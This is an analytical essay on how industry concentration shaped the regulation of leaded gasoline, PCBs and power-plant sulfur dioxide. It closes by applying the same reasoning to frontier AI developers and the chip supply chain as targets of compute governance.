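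General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, as Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* recounts. In 1970 it announced that it would build cars for unleaded fuel, because it needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust gases and lead ruins them. Since it no longer owned a share of Ethyl, it could abandon the lead business it had created at no cost to itself.

### Removing lead at the refinery

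EPA issued its first limits on lead in gasoline in December 1973. All four makers of lead additives sued. A panel of the appeals court struck the rule down, but the full court upheld it in 1976 by five votes to four. By then EPA also required filling stations to offer unleaded fuel for new cars with catalytic converters, and required carmakers to fit those cars with filler inlets too narrow for the nozzles used for leaded fuel.

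EPA did not cap the output of the additive makers, as it later would with CFC producers. It set limits for their customers, the refineries, of which there were 324 in 1981. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, trace how it tightened them:

| From | Limit, grams of lead per gallon | Applied to the average of |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8, then 0.5 a year later | All gasoline |
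| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded gasoline only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded gasoline only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded gasoline only |
| January 1996 | Ban | All motor gasoline |

These limits applied to large refineries. The smallest ones could use up to 2.65 grams per gallon until mid-1983. The 1982 limit was about as strict as the one before it, despite the higher number, because by then about half of all gasoline was unleaded, and an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over all gasoline allowed roughly 1 gram per gallon in the leaded half.

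The rules nearly collapsed in 1982. The Reagan administration was looking for regulations to relax, small refineries wanted relief, and the additive makers argued that limits were unnecessary because lead use was declining anyway. Most refiners supported repeal at first, but some large ones had already paid for equipment to make high-octane fuel without lead and did not want smaller rivals to avoid the same expense. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the episode, says that refiners were also responding to public opinion, which strongly opposed deregulation. EPA instead tightened the limits and let refineries trade lead credits.

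Under the limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, a refinery that made 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline averaging 0.9 grams would use 20 million grams less than its limit. It could sell the difference as credits to a refinery that made the same amount of gasoline averaging 1.3 grams and so exceeded its limit by 20 million grams, and both would comply. At a cent a gram, near the top of the early price range, the second refinery would pay $200,000. Traded credits rose from about 7 percent of all lead used in mid-1983 to over half in mid-1987. Congress later adopted tradable permits for sulfur dioxide from power plants.

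In 1985 EPA also let refineries save credits for use before the end of 1987. They saved credits for 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than EPA had expected, and Newell and Rogers estimate that this cut refineries' costs by over $225 million. The limit of 0.1 grams per gallon was therefore less strict at first than it looks, because the credits covered as much lead as the limit would have allowed in 106 billion gallons, about all the gasoline Americans burned in a year.

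Average blood lead among Americans aged 1 to 74 fell from 12.8 micrograms per deciliter in 1976–1980 to 2.8 in 1988–1991, according to national health surveys. Food companies stopped using lead solder in cans over the same period, so the reduction of lead in gasoline was not the only cause. But the average fell by 37 percent during the first survey, while the lead used in gasoline dropped by about half.

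Newell and Rogers attribute only 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988 to the refinery limits, a reduction of more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel. The decisive point of control may have been car manufacturing, which also involved few firms, though old cars took more than a decade to wear out.

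### The last customers

Leaded gasoline was still sold elsewhere after rich countries phased it out. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, according to UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign*. That year UNEP helped found the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which gave governments technical advice and, according to IISD's SDG Knowledge Hub, helped with investment in refinery upgrades. Ipieca's *The global end of leaded petrol* (2021) notes that Ipieca, the oil industry's environmental association, was a founding member.

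Sub-Saharan Africa switched to unleaded gasoline by 2006. The countries that took longest included Afghanistan, Iraq, Myanmar, North Korea and Yemen, according to Atieno, and Algeria's filling stations sold the last leaded gasoline in July 2021. Governments phased it out without a binding treaty. A country that removes lead from its gasoline mainly protects its own children, so it has little reason to wait for others. Imported cars with catalytic converters also needed unleaded gasoline.

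By this time the additive came mainly from one company, Octel, which renamed itself Innospec in 2006. Ethyl had closed its last plant in 1994 and resold Octel's product. Britain stopped general sales of leaded gasoline in 2000 but let Octel keep exporting the additive from its Cheshire plant. A ban on those exports might have ended most of the trade years earlier, since few companies would have wanted to enter such a dangerous and shrinking business. It might also have left some refineries unable to make usable fuel.

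Innospec used bribery to slow the decline. From 2000 to 2007 it routinely paid officials to keep buying the additive for state-owned refineries in Iraq and Indonesia, according to a complaint by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Ropes & Gray's *Innospec Agrees to Pay $40.2 Million for Global Corruption Settlement* (2010) puts the bribes paid or promised at more than $9.2 million, for contracts worth $176 million, about 19 times as much.

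In Indonesia, Innospec's bribes persuaded officials to order more lead additive than the country needed. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the sentencing memorandum, the company paid about $2.9 million and made $21.5 million in profit between 2000 and 2005. Innospec admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had paid Iraqi oil ministry officials to keep a competing additive out of the country's refineries. Because the refineries were state-owned, buying was concentrated as well as selling, and a few officials could keep lead in an entire country's fuel.

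Innospec settled with American and British authorities in March 2010 for less than a quarter of the value of the contracts. In Britain, two executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted two more, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*.

### Leaded fuel for small aircraft

Most piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and Innospec is the main supplier of the lead additive. The usual grade may contain up to 2.1 grams of lead per gallon, about 20 times the American limit for leaded car gasoline in 1986. In October 2026, *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the airport had sold over a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years, although it also offered an unleaded fuel. A million gallons could contain up to 2.1 tonnes of lead.

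Chemistry is no longer the main obstacle. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a 100-octane unleaded fuel for the whole piston fleet in 2022, but only four airports sold it in November 2026, according to *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2* (Papaefstathiou, 2026). This pilot's account blames every institution involved for short-term thinking. Some engine and aircraft makers have been slow to accept the fuel, and airports hesitate to stock two kinds of fuel. In July 2026 the FAA extended its approval of a rival unleaded fuel to over 1,200 more engine models and 1,600 airframes (Walsh, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*, 2026).

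In 2024, Congress also required airports that sold leaded aviation gasoline to keep selling it until the end of 2030 unless a suitable replacement is available. The FAA's final transition plan keeps 2030 as the goal but leaves the detailed national and Alaskan schedules open (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). The agency's deputy administrator called the timetable aggressive.

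### What Monsanto knew

Manufacturers worldwide made about 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs between 1930 and 1993. Monsanto made more than half, according to Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues' *Persistent Problem* (2022). Weber's *Action Plan Options and Considerations for Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) and Polychlorinated Naphthalenes* (2025) attributes 65 percent to Monsanto and Germany's Bayer combined, and 25 percent to three other producers. Those shares imply a global HHI of at least 2,900, compared with at least 790 for CFC makers.

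Monsanto recognized that PCBs were toxic soon after large-scale production began in the 1930s. The company maintained that they posed little risk inside sealed equipment such as transformers, but it also sold them for paints, sealants, inks and carbonless copy paper, from which they could escape. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported finding PCBs in the environment.

Monsanto formed a committee to deal with the problem. The *Minutes of Aroclor "Ad Hoc" Committee* (1969) list the committee's objectives as permitting continued sales and profits of Aroclor, the company's brand of PCBs, developing new uses, and protecting the company's image. Another memo from September 1969 proposed to "let govt prove its case on a case by case basis", according to India Environment Portal's *Monsanto continued selling PCBs for years despite knowing health risks, archives reveal*. Two months later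 a presentation to senior managers called PCBs highly toxic to birds and the contamination "a worldwide ecological problem".

Monsanto then commissioned toxicity tests from Industrial Bio-Test, the country's largest private laboratory. Rosner and Markowitz describe in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* how the laboratory's work for Monsanto involved manipulation and outright fraud, and say that the scandal led to convictions of employees of both companies. According to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health, the laboratory reported that three PCB products did not cause cancer, although the test conditions were compromised. The laboratory did 35 to 40 percent of the country's private toxicity tests, so regulators were relying on a concentrated source of evidence about an industry that was itself concentrated.

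Between 1970 and 1972, Monsanto stopped selling PCBs for open uses and limited sales to makers of sealed electrical equipment. American output fell by about half. Congress banned PCB manufacture through the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Monsanto stopped making PCBs in 1977, and the ban took effect in 1979.

PCBs brought in only about 1 percent of Monsanto's revenue around 1970, a smaller share than CFCs did at DuPont in 1987. By the earlier reasoning, Monsanto should have found them easy to give up. It left the market before the law required it to, and its withdrawal from open uses protected many people sooner than a rule would have. But Monsanto took eleven years after Jensen's discovery to stop production, while Sweden took only six to pass a law against PCBs. Judging from the memos, Monsanto also feared lawsuits, which would cost it money whether or not it kept selling PCBs.

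Other producers continued after its departure. A factory in Czechoslovakia made PCBs until 1984, and Melymuk and colleagues report that North Korea was still making them. No international ban existed until the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lived toxic chemicals that governments adopted in 2001 and that took effect in 2004.

### A stock that grew

Unlike the CFC banks, the PCB stock grew, as 1.3 million tonnes of the pure chemical became about 17 million tonnes of contaminated oil, equipment and waste. The treaty covers anything that contains more than 50 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram, so one kilogram of PCBs can turn 20 tonnes of clean oil into hazardous waste. Repair shops often contaminated oil by accident when they used the same pumps and hoses to refill different transformers.

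Sealants and paints containing PCBs are harder to find than transformers because most countries leave them out of their inventories. Germany had an estimated 12,000 tonnes of PCBs in such uses in 2013, which released 7 to 12 tonnes a year. *Import, use, and emissions of PCBs in Switzerland from 1930 to 2100* estimates that the amount passing through demolition and renovation in Switzerland peaked only in 2016, and that Swiss landfills will still hold 200 tonnes in 2100.

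The Stockholm Convention set deadlines of 2025 for taking PCB equipment out of use and 2028 for the sound management of the waste. Both are weaker than the Montreal Protocol's limits because countries promise only to "make determined efforts" to meet them. In April 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that the goals seemed unattainable, with 30 percent of countries on track.

Harte (2024), in *Towards the 2025 and 2028 targets on PCB elimination*, gives the latest cumulative totals that countries have reported to the treaty's secretariat:

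| Thousand tonnes | Destroyed at home | Exported for disposal |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 166 | 215 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 83 | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 74 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 9 | 13 |
| Africa | 1 | 8 |
| World | 333 | 260 |

The two columns add up to 593,000 tonnes, but a country that destroys imported waste may count it again as its own. The true amount is still probably much larger. Only 88 of 185 parties filed a report in the 2022 round, and a UN assessment found that the world had eliminated close to 3 million tonnes, or 17 percent of the stock, by 2016. Eliminating the remaining 14 million or so would take about 70 years at the rate of 200,000 tonnes a year that Melymuk and colleagues give.

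The first deadline has passed, but there is no official count of which parties met it. The treaty's working group was still drafting its progress report in June 2026, according to the BRS Secretariat's *Eleventh meeting of the PCB Small Intersessional Working Group (PCB SIWG)* (2026). Funding is also short. In *Exploring financing pathways for PCB elimination under the Stockholm Convention*, Todorovic estimates that $3.47 billion is needed for 2026–2030. The main new program amounts to $206.8 million, or 6 percent of that.

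### Monitoring, bargaining and enforcement compared

The small number of additive makers helped EPA even though its limits applied to refineries. EPA could check the lead each refinery reported using against the makers' sales records. It had no similar way to check gasoline volumes, and Newell and Rogers found that more enforcement cases involved false figures for gasoline than for lead. This difference supports the prediction about monitoring unusually well, because the same refineries reported both numbers to the same agency.

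EPA lost some of this advantage by letting almost anyone trade. Large service stations discovered that adding alcohol to leaded gasoline lowered its average lead content and earned credits. Under the 1.1-gram limit, a station that added 100,000 gallons of alcohol gained 110,000 grams of credit, worth $2,200 to $5,500 at 1985 prices. About 600 of these blenders soon joined the 250 or so refineries, and the blenders' reports contained so many mistakes that officials had to process many by hand.

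PCB owners are even more scattered, and the American register of PCB transformers missed most of them. It listed 20,130 transformers between 1998 and 2018, while disposal records for the same years show more than 180,000. Regulators could have started with Monsanto's sales records in the 1970s, but those would not have shown who bought a transformer second-hand or where a repair shop had spread the oil.

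Neither industry found a way to profit from a ban, as DuPont hoped to with CFCs. Lead was replaced mostly by changes in refining, so the business went to refiners and their equipment suppliers. Ethyl and Octel could expect little but losses, and they resisted for as long as the theory would predict. Ethyl lost in the United States because other concentrated industries opposed it. Carmakers needed unleaded fuel, and large refiners had learned to make it. Stigler's livestock farmers were similarly organized enough to hold off the veterinarians.

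By the time governments negotiated the Stockholm Convention, almost no PCB makers remained to oppose it. That probably made agreement easier, but it also left no industry whose production quotas a treaty could cut. Instead, each government had to find the owners of PCBs in its own territory and persuade or compel them to pay for disposal.

Enforcement was harder further down the supply chain in both cases. EPA had expected a few large refiners to commit most of the lead violations and planned accordingly, but most offenders were small refiners with small amounts of credit. Computer checks of their reports produced 71 notices of violation through 1986, with proposed penalties of $17.8 million. After EPA began auditing suspects, it issued 17 notices in 1987, with proposed penalties of over $54 million. Violations declined as audits increased.

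Owners of PCBs often break the rules because proper disposal costs money and old oil has other uses. Melymuk and colleagues cite reports of owners in Malawi pouring suspect oil onto the ground before anyone could test it, and of people in Ghana using PCB oil in beauty creams. But enforcement can still work when owners are scattered. Toronto had 455 sites with an estimated 424 tonnes of pure PCBs in 2006. After Canada set binding deadlines and sent inspectors, seven sites with less than a tonne remained in 2016. Many of the owners were utilities or owned office towers, which made them easier to find and better able to pay for disposal than a village repair shop.

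When a few large companies make a chemical, courts also have someone to hold responsible. According to Weber, Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, is paying American claimants billions of dollars. Weber suggests that PCB makers should help fund the cleanup worldwide, but so far producers have paid only through such settlements. Even identifying whom to sue takes work. San Mateo County in California, for example, sued three companies that had taken on the original Monsanto's liabilities. PCBs reached at least 114 countries, most of which never had a domestic producer to sue.

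## Sulfur dioxide from power plants

When coal burns, the sulfur in it becomes sulfur dioxide. In the air the gas turns into sulfuric acid, which can fall as acid rain hundreds of miles downwind. Electric utilities released about 70 percent of American sulfur dioxide in 1985, almost all of it from coal. The rest came from smelters, paper mills, boilers and diesel engines. In 1990 Congress capped the utilities' emissions and let power companies trade permits, as refineries had traded lead credits. According to Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, nobody seriously considered including the other sources, which were smaller and more varied and had no reliable records of past emissions.

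The program started with 110 power plants. They had to cut their sulfur dioxide emissions by about 3.5 million tons a year and could still emit 5.7 million, so they must have been emitting around 9.2 million, nearly 60 percent of the industry's total. There were many more of these plants than CFC makers, but they emitted an average of 84,000 tons a year each, and none could relocate.

### A decade of blocked bills

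Earlier laws had made acid rain worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to limits on the concentration of sulfur dioxide near the ground, and utilities met them partly by building more than 400 tall chimneys (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012). The chimneys spread the gas over a wider area and gave it more time to turn into acid. Stricter limits for new plants also encouraged utilities to keep old ones running. By 1985, units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants released 83 percent of the industry's sulfur dioxide.

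In 1977 Congress changed the law so that new coal plants needed scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. This protected the miners of high-sulfur coal, because a utility that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for low-sulfur coal.

Cleaning up the old plants would have cost a few Midwestern states the most. West Virginia's power plants released about 1,030 pounds of sulfur dioxide a year per resident, Ohio's 426 and California's half a pound. Some bills proposed sharing the cost through a national electricity tax, which in Wilson's terms would have made concentrated costs diffuse. But western and northeastern states did not want to pay for cleaning up Ohio's plants.

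Three politicians stopped these bills through most of the 1980s. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate's Democrats, represented West Virginia, which both mined and burned high-sulfur coal. President Reagan opposed most environmental regulation. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House committee in charge, blocked every amendment to the Clean Air Act because he feared it would also tighten limits on car exhaust, so part of the resistance to a sulfur law came from the car industry, which emitted very little sulfur.

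The deadlock ended after the 1988 elections. George H. W. Bush had promised to be an environmental president, and George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as majority leader. The Sierra Club's membership grew more than sixfold between 1980 and 1990, while employment in eastern coal mines fell from about 202,000 to 115,000. Most of the pollution still came from plants built before 1970, so the number of sources can't explain why Congress acted in 1990 but not in 1982.

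### Free allowances

The government gave utilities nearly all the permits, called allowances, for free. Each one lets its holder emit a ton of sulfur dioxide in a given year or any later year. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered 263 generating units at the 110 plants, and another 182 units joined early, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program*. The basic formula for a unit was

allowances = 2.5 × yearly fuel use in 1985–87 ÷ 2,000

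where 2.5 is the permitted pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel, and dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. Suppose a unit burned coal worth 20 million million Btu a year and emitted 4 pounds for each million. It emitted 40,000 tons and received 25,000 allowances, so its owner had to cut 15,000 tons, buy 15,000 allowances, or do some of each.

The second phase began in 2000 and covered nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the contiguous United States, more than 2,000 units. The basic rate fell to 1.2 pounds, which would give the same unit 12,000 allowances. The cap eventually settled at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the industry emitted in 1980.

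Congress departed from the formula to help particular states. Plants in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois shared an extra 200,000 allowances a year in the first phase. Utilities that installed scrubbers could draw on a separate reserve of 3.5 million, which also helped miners by keeping up demand for high-sulfur coal.

| | Allowances a year, 1995–1999 | Difference from the basic formula | Average scrubber bonus a year |
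|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 960,200 | +58,237 | 167,442 |
| Indiana | 717,064 | +47,424 | 104,323 |
| Illinois | 394,256 | +25,201 | 0 |
| Georgia | 581,600 | −26,123 | 0 |
| Pennsylvania | 534,140 | −26,063 | 76,441 |
| West Virginia | 497,870 | −20,961 | 96,131 |

The third column compares each state's share with what the formula would give it when scaled to the same national total. At the expected price of $200 an allowance, Ohio's gains in the last two columns were worth about $45 million a year.

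The rules for the second phase had about 30 provisions. One of them favored North Dakota plants that burned lignite, a low-grade coal, and the state's senator Quentin Burdick chaired the environment committee. But the law contained a "ratchet", which scaled down almost all allocations to fit a fixed total. Giving one utility an extra allowance therefore mostly reduced what other utilities received, and Congress could favor particular utilities without letting emissions grow. When EPA calculated the allocations in 1992, the ratchet removed 9.6 percent of the allowances, about twice what most participants had expected.

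Miners did less well. Byrd proposed generous aid for those who would lose their jobs, but Bush threatened to veto any bill that included it, and the Senate rejected it by one vote. Congress instead authorized $250 million for displaced workers of all kinds, and the government had spent less than $29 million of it by May 1995.

These payments resemble the compensation that Oye and Maxwell recommend, but they may not have decided the outcome. Joskow and Schmalensee compared the actual allocation with several simpler rules and found that the states that mined and burned high-sulfur coal got fewer allowances than they would have under plausible alternatives. Some of these states may have accepted fewer allowances later in return for more in the first five years. Schmalensee had helped negotiate the law for the Bush administration, which gave him inside knowledge but may also have biased him.

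Free allocation probably mattered more than the special favors. Observers expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year, and utilities would have fought hard against having to buy them at auction. The favors may have won over particular legislators, but the Senate first passed its version of the whole clean air bill 89 to 11, and the House first passed its version 401 to 21. These margins suggest that the coal states could no longer have stopped the bill.

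### A meter in every chimney

The law required utilities to monitor their chimneys continuously. A chimney that releases 100 million cubic feet of gas an hour, with sulfur dioxide at 1,000 parts per million, emits about 8.3 tons of sulfur dioxide an hour and uses up about 8.3 allowances. EPA records allowances in a computer system and deducts each plant's emissions from its balance after the end of the year.

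An operator can't save allowances by switching off the monitor. When readings are missing, EPA deducts allowances for estimated emissions, and the estimates tend to rise the longer the gap lasts. NRG Energy's Limestone plant in Texas reported about 17,000 tons of sulfur dioxide in 2025, almost four times as much as in 2024. The company blamed a broken monitor and the rules for filling in missing data, and said the plant had emitted less than it reported (Reilly, 2026, *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*).

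A company without enough allowances owes a fine for each excess ton and must also make up the excess later. Congress set the fine at $2,000 a ton, and it rises with inflation. It is $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and companies must pay it without waiting for a demand from EPA. Allowances have cost much less than the fine, even when their price briefly passed $1,200 in 2005.

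The fine could be this low because the monitors made detection nearly certain. The repair shop in the earlier example had a 1 percent chance of being inspected, so the fine had to be a hundred times what its owner gained by cheating. A power company that expects EPA to count every ton will comply if the fine is slightly higher than the price of an allowance.

Burtraw and Swift (1996) found virtually 100 percent compliance without any enforcement action, and EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) shows 100 percent for 2022. The earlier result is better evidence because by 2022 emissions were so far below the cap that hardly any company could have run short of allowances. Even in the 1990s, though, many companies cut emissions more than required and saved the extra allowances, which made compliance easier.

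### How much was cheap coal

| | Sulfur dioxide from power plants, million tons |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 17.5 |
| 1990 | 15.9 |
| 2004 | 10.2 |
| 2010 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 0.85 |

Emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, although coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. The cuts also cost much less than early forecasts. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) compares estimates of the program's yearly cost in 2010, in 2000 dollars. The utilities' trade association forecast $7.5 billion in 1989, and EPA forecast $6.1 billion a year later. In 1998, when some actual results were available, the utilities' research institute estimated $1.7 billion and the think tank Resources for the Future estimated $1.1 billion.

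Part of the saving came from cheaper rail shipping. Coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana is low in sulfur and cheap to mine, but most coal plants are in the eastern half of the country. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own rates, and the average cost of shipping this coal to Midwestern plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants would have switched to it even without an acid rain law. Emissions at the units in the program were already falling from 1985 to 1993.

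Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about one-third of the early reductions to railroad deregulation and two-thirds to the program. They also report how the original 263 units complied:

| Main method | Share of units | Share of reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to or blending in lower-sulfur coal | 52% | 59% |
| Scrubbers | 10% | 28% |
| Extra allowances and some switching | 32% | 9% |
| Closing the unit | 3% | 2% |
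| Other | 3% | 2% |

The two-thirds reflects the whole program, including the cap, not just trading. The 9 percent in the third row doesn't measure the effect of trading either, because whoever supplied those allowances had to make larger cuts elsewhere. A better measure is how much more it would have cost to reach the same goal without trading. Studies estimate that trading saved 15 to 90 percent, depending on which alternative rule they assume. A rule requiring scrubbers everywhere, for instance, would have kept utilities from taking full advantage of the cheap coal. Utilities still missed many chances to save at first. One study found that in 1995 they spent $280 million, or 51 percent, more than the cheapest possible plan would have cost.

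The people who gained the most from the program had not lobbied for it. Congress intended the program to protect lakes and forests, which have recovered slowly. Later research showed that sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that harm people's health, and better health accounts for over 95 percent of the program's estimated benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion a year.

Congress had not given EPA the power to tighten the cap when this evidence appeared. EPA tried to cut emissions further through a separate rule that still allowed trading across state lines, but a federal court struck it down in July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in one day. The replacement rule limited emissions state by state, which left little use for the national allowances, and they sold for 56 cents at EPA's 2012 auction.

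The cap remains in force but no longer constrains emissions. Sulfur dioxide from coal plants rose by 18 percent in 2025 but, at 705,000 tons, was only 8 percent of the cap. Coal power grew by 13 percent, so plants also emitted more sulfur dioxide per unit of electricity on average. Emissions rose by 24 percent at 71 plants that President Trump had exempted from limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, about twice the increase at other coal plants, according to NRDC's *Coal Pollution Spiked After Trump Administration's "Free Pass to Pollute"*. EPA replied that those limits had little or nothing to do with sulfur dioxide.

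### India's 540 units

India set sulfur dioxide limits for coal plants in December 2015 and gave them two years to comply. The rule covered nearly 540 generating units, about twice as many as the first phase of the American program but far fewer than the second. The government then extended the deadline several times. In 2025, 92 percent of the plants still had no scrubber, according to Construction World's *SO₂ Norm Deadline Extended for Coal Power Plants Again*.

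In July 2025 the environment ministry exempted most of them. Construction World's *India Eases FGD Norms for Most Coal Power Plants* (2025) gives the share of plants in each category:

| Category | Location | Share of plants | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within 10 km of the Delhi region or a city of over a million | 10% | Comply by the end of 2027 |
| B | Within 10 km of a critically polluted area or a city that fails air standards | 11% | Case by case |
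| C | Everywhere else | 79% | Exempt if the chimney is tall enough |

Plants that will retire before the end of 2030 are also exempt. Mondaq's *Installation of Flue Gas De-sulfurization System* shows that the ministry had already set the 2027 date in 2024, although ThePrint describes it as a three-year extension. Plants that miss their deadline owe a charge on each unit of electricity they generate, so every extension also postponed the charge.

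The ministry acted after plant owners and others asked for relief. Fox Mandal's *Sulphur dioxide emission norms relaxed* lists their reasons, which included a shortage of scrubber suppliers, disruption from COVID-19, rising prices, the burden on consumers and low levels of sulfur dioxide in the air. Expense was a serious objection, since the equipment would have cost about $30 billion, or $56 million per unit. Switching fuel would have helped less than it did in the United States because Indian coal is already fairly low in sulfur. The owners also received no allowances to sell.

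The argument about air quality is weaker because sulfur dioxide turns into fine particles as it travels. A member of parliament asked why the ministry chose a 10-kilometer radius if the pollution spreads up to 200 kilometers (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, *Installing of FGD System*, 2025). Exempting plants with tall chimneys also repeats the American approach of the 1970s, which protected nearby air by sending the pollution farther away. A year after the change, most of the sulfur dioxide around Delhi came from exempted plants, according to an analysis described in Das's *Most sulphur dioxide around Delhi comes from coal plants exempted* (2026).

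Even the plants near big cities may not meet their deadline. In September 2026 India's Supreme Court heard a request for a binding timetable for scrubbers at Category A plants and sent the petitioner to the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court, as webindia123's *SC asks petitioner to approach NGT on FGD systems in thermal plants* (2026) reports. Indian officials know where all these plants are and could meter their chimneys as EPA does. In the United States, the limited number of large chimneys made the sulfur law cheap to enforce once Congress had passed it, but earlier bills had failed for a decade even though the chimneys were the same.

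## Frontier AI developers and chip makers

A frontier AI developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third. Governments worry that such models could help people build cyberweapons or biological weapons, or that developers could lose control of the models. Like the damage from CFCs, these dangers would be worldwide but start with a few companies, and some writers have compared the two. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international body to stop unchecked development of the most advanced systems, cites the CFC phase-out as a precedent.

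There is no agreement, however, on what to count, because the same AI model can tutor a child or write malicious code, whereas a tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it. Most proposals count computing power, or "compute", because developers need thousands of specialized chips to train a frontier model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument for regulating AI through these chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that come from only a few suppliers. A regulator can find large data centers, keep chips from particular buyers, and measure how much computing the chips do.

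### From chip-making machines to models

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips. Contract factories, called foundries, make the chips with machines that print tiny circuits using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Data center owners buy them and often rent them out to developers.

| Stage | Largest firm | Top-four share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine makers | ASML, 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
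| Foundries, late 2025 | TSMC, 70.4% | at least 83% | at least 5,030 | at most 2 |
| AI chip designers, late 2025 | Nvidia, 65.5% | 97% | 4,820 | 2.1 |
| Owners of AI chips, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | at least 59% | at least 1,150 | at most 9 |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. The foundry row uses the revenue shares in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Taiwan's TSMC led Samsung, with 7.1 percent, and China's SMIC, with about 5.2 percent, calculated from its revenue. These shares cover phone chips and many other products as well as AI chips. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, defines the industry more broadly and expects TSMC to have only 44 percent of it in 2026. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips alone is probably higher than either figure, because Nvidia and most of its rivals depend on it.

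Among chip designers, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million of its H100 chips in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) reports that Nvidia still supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026, but Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) gives it about 90 percent of the market. The higher figure may leave out chips that Google makes for its own use, though the article does not explain the calculation.

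The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about 25 percent. The minimum HHI in the table assumes that the other four companies split the remaining 46 percentage points equally.

CFC production was less concentrated than AI chip design. If DuPont was the largest CFC maker, with 24 percent of the world total, the HHI for CFC makers could not have been much above 2,300, which is less than half the figure for chip designers.

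Developers are harder to place in the table because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The rest ran advertising systems, search features and other companies' models, among other things. A rule for a handful of developers could therefore cover the most capable models but only a minority of AI computing.

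The HHI also does not show that new companies may enter the chip market. Huxiu reports that about 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs. They have an incentive to compete with Nvidia, which sells its best chips for about $30,000 each and earns a margin of 75 percent. But most of these companies would need a foundry with EUV machines, so more competition among designers would not necessarily reduce concentration further upstream. TSMC also has rivals in Intel and Samsung, which both brought chips made with the newest "2-nanometer" process to market in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

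Nvidia's customers are also concentrated. The four or five largest provide about half of its data center revenue, and some of them design their own chips. By Olson's logic, both sides of this market could easily organize to fight a rule they disliked.

### Five to ten companies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international rules can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers. By comparison, each good that countries control because it could help build a nuclear weapon has 6 to 59 manufacturers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that domestic law can deal with a few firms without a large new bureaucracy.

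In Belfield's plan, developers would notify their government before a large training run, and regulators might eventually have to approve it. An international agency would check each country's rules, and countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. This restriction would work much like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members, but it might be more effective because very few countries can make advanced AI chips, whereas South Korea could make its own CFCs.

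Belfield says the plan would be much less compelling if scaling up computing power stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Belfield was also a main author on the 2024 paper on compute, so the two works don't support the idea independently.

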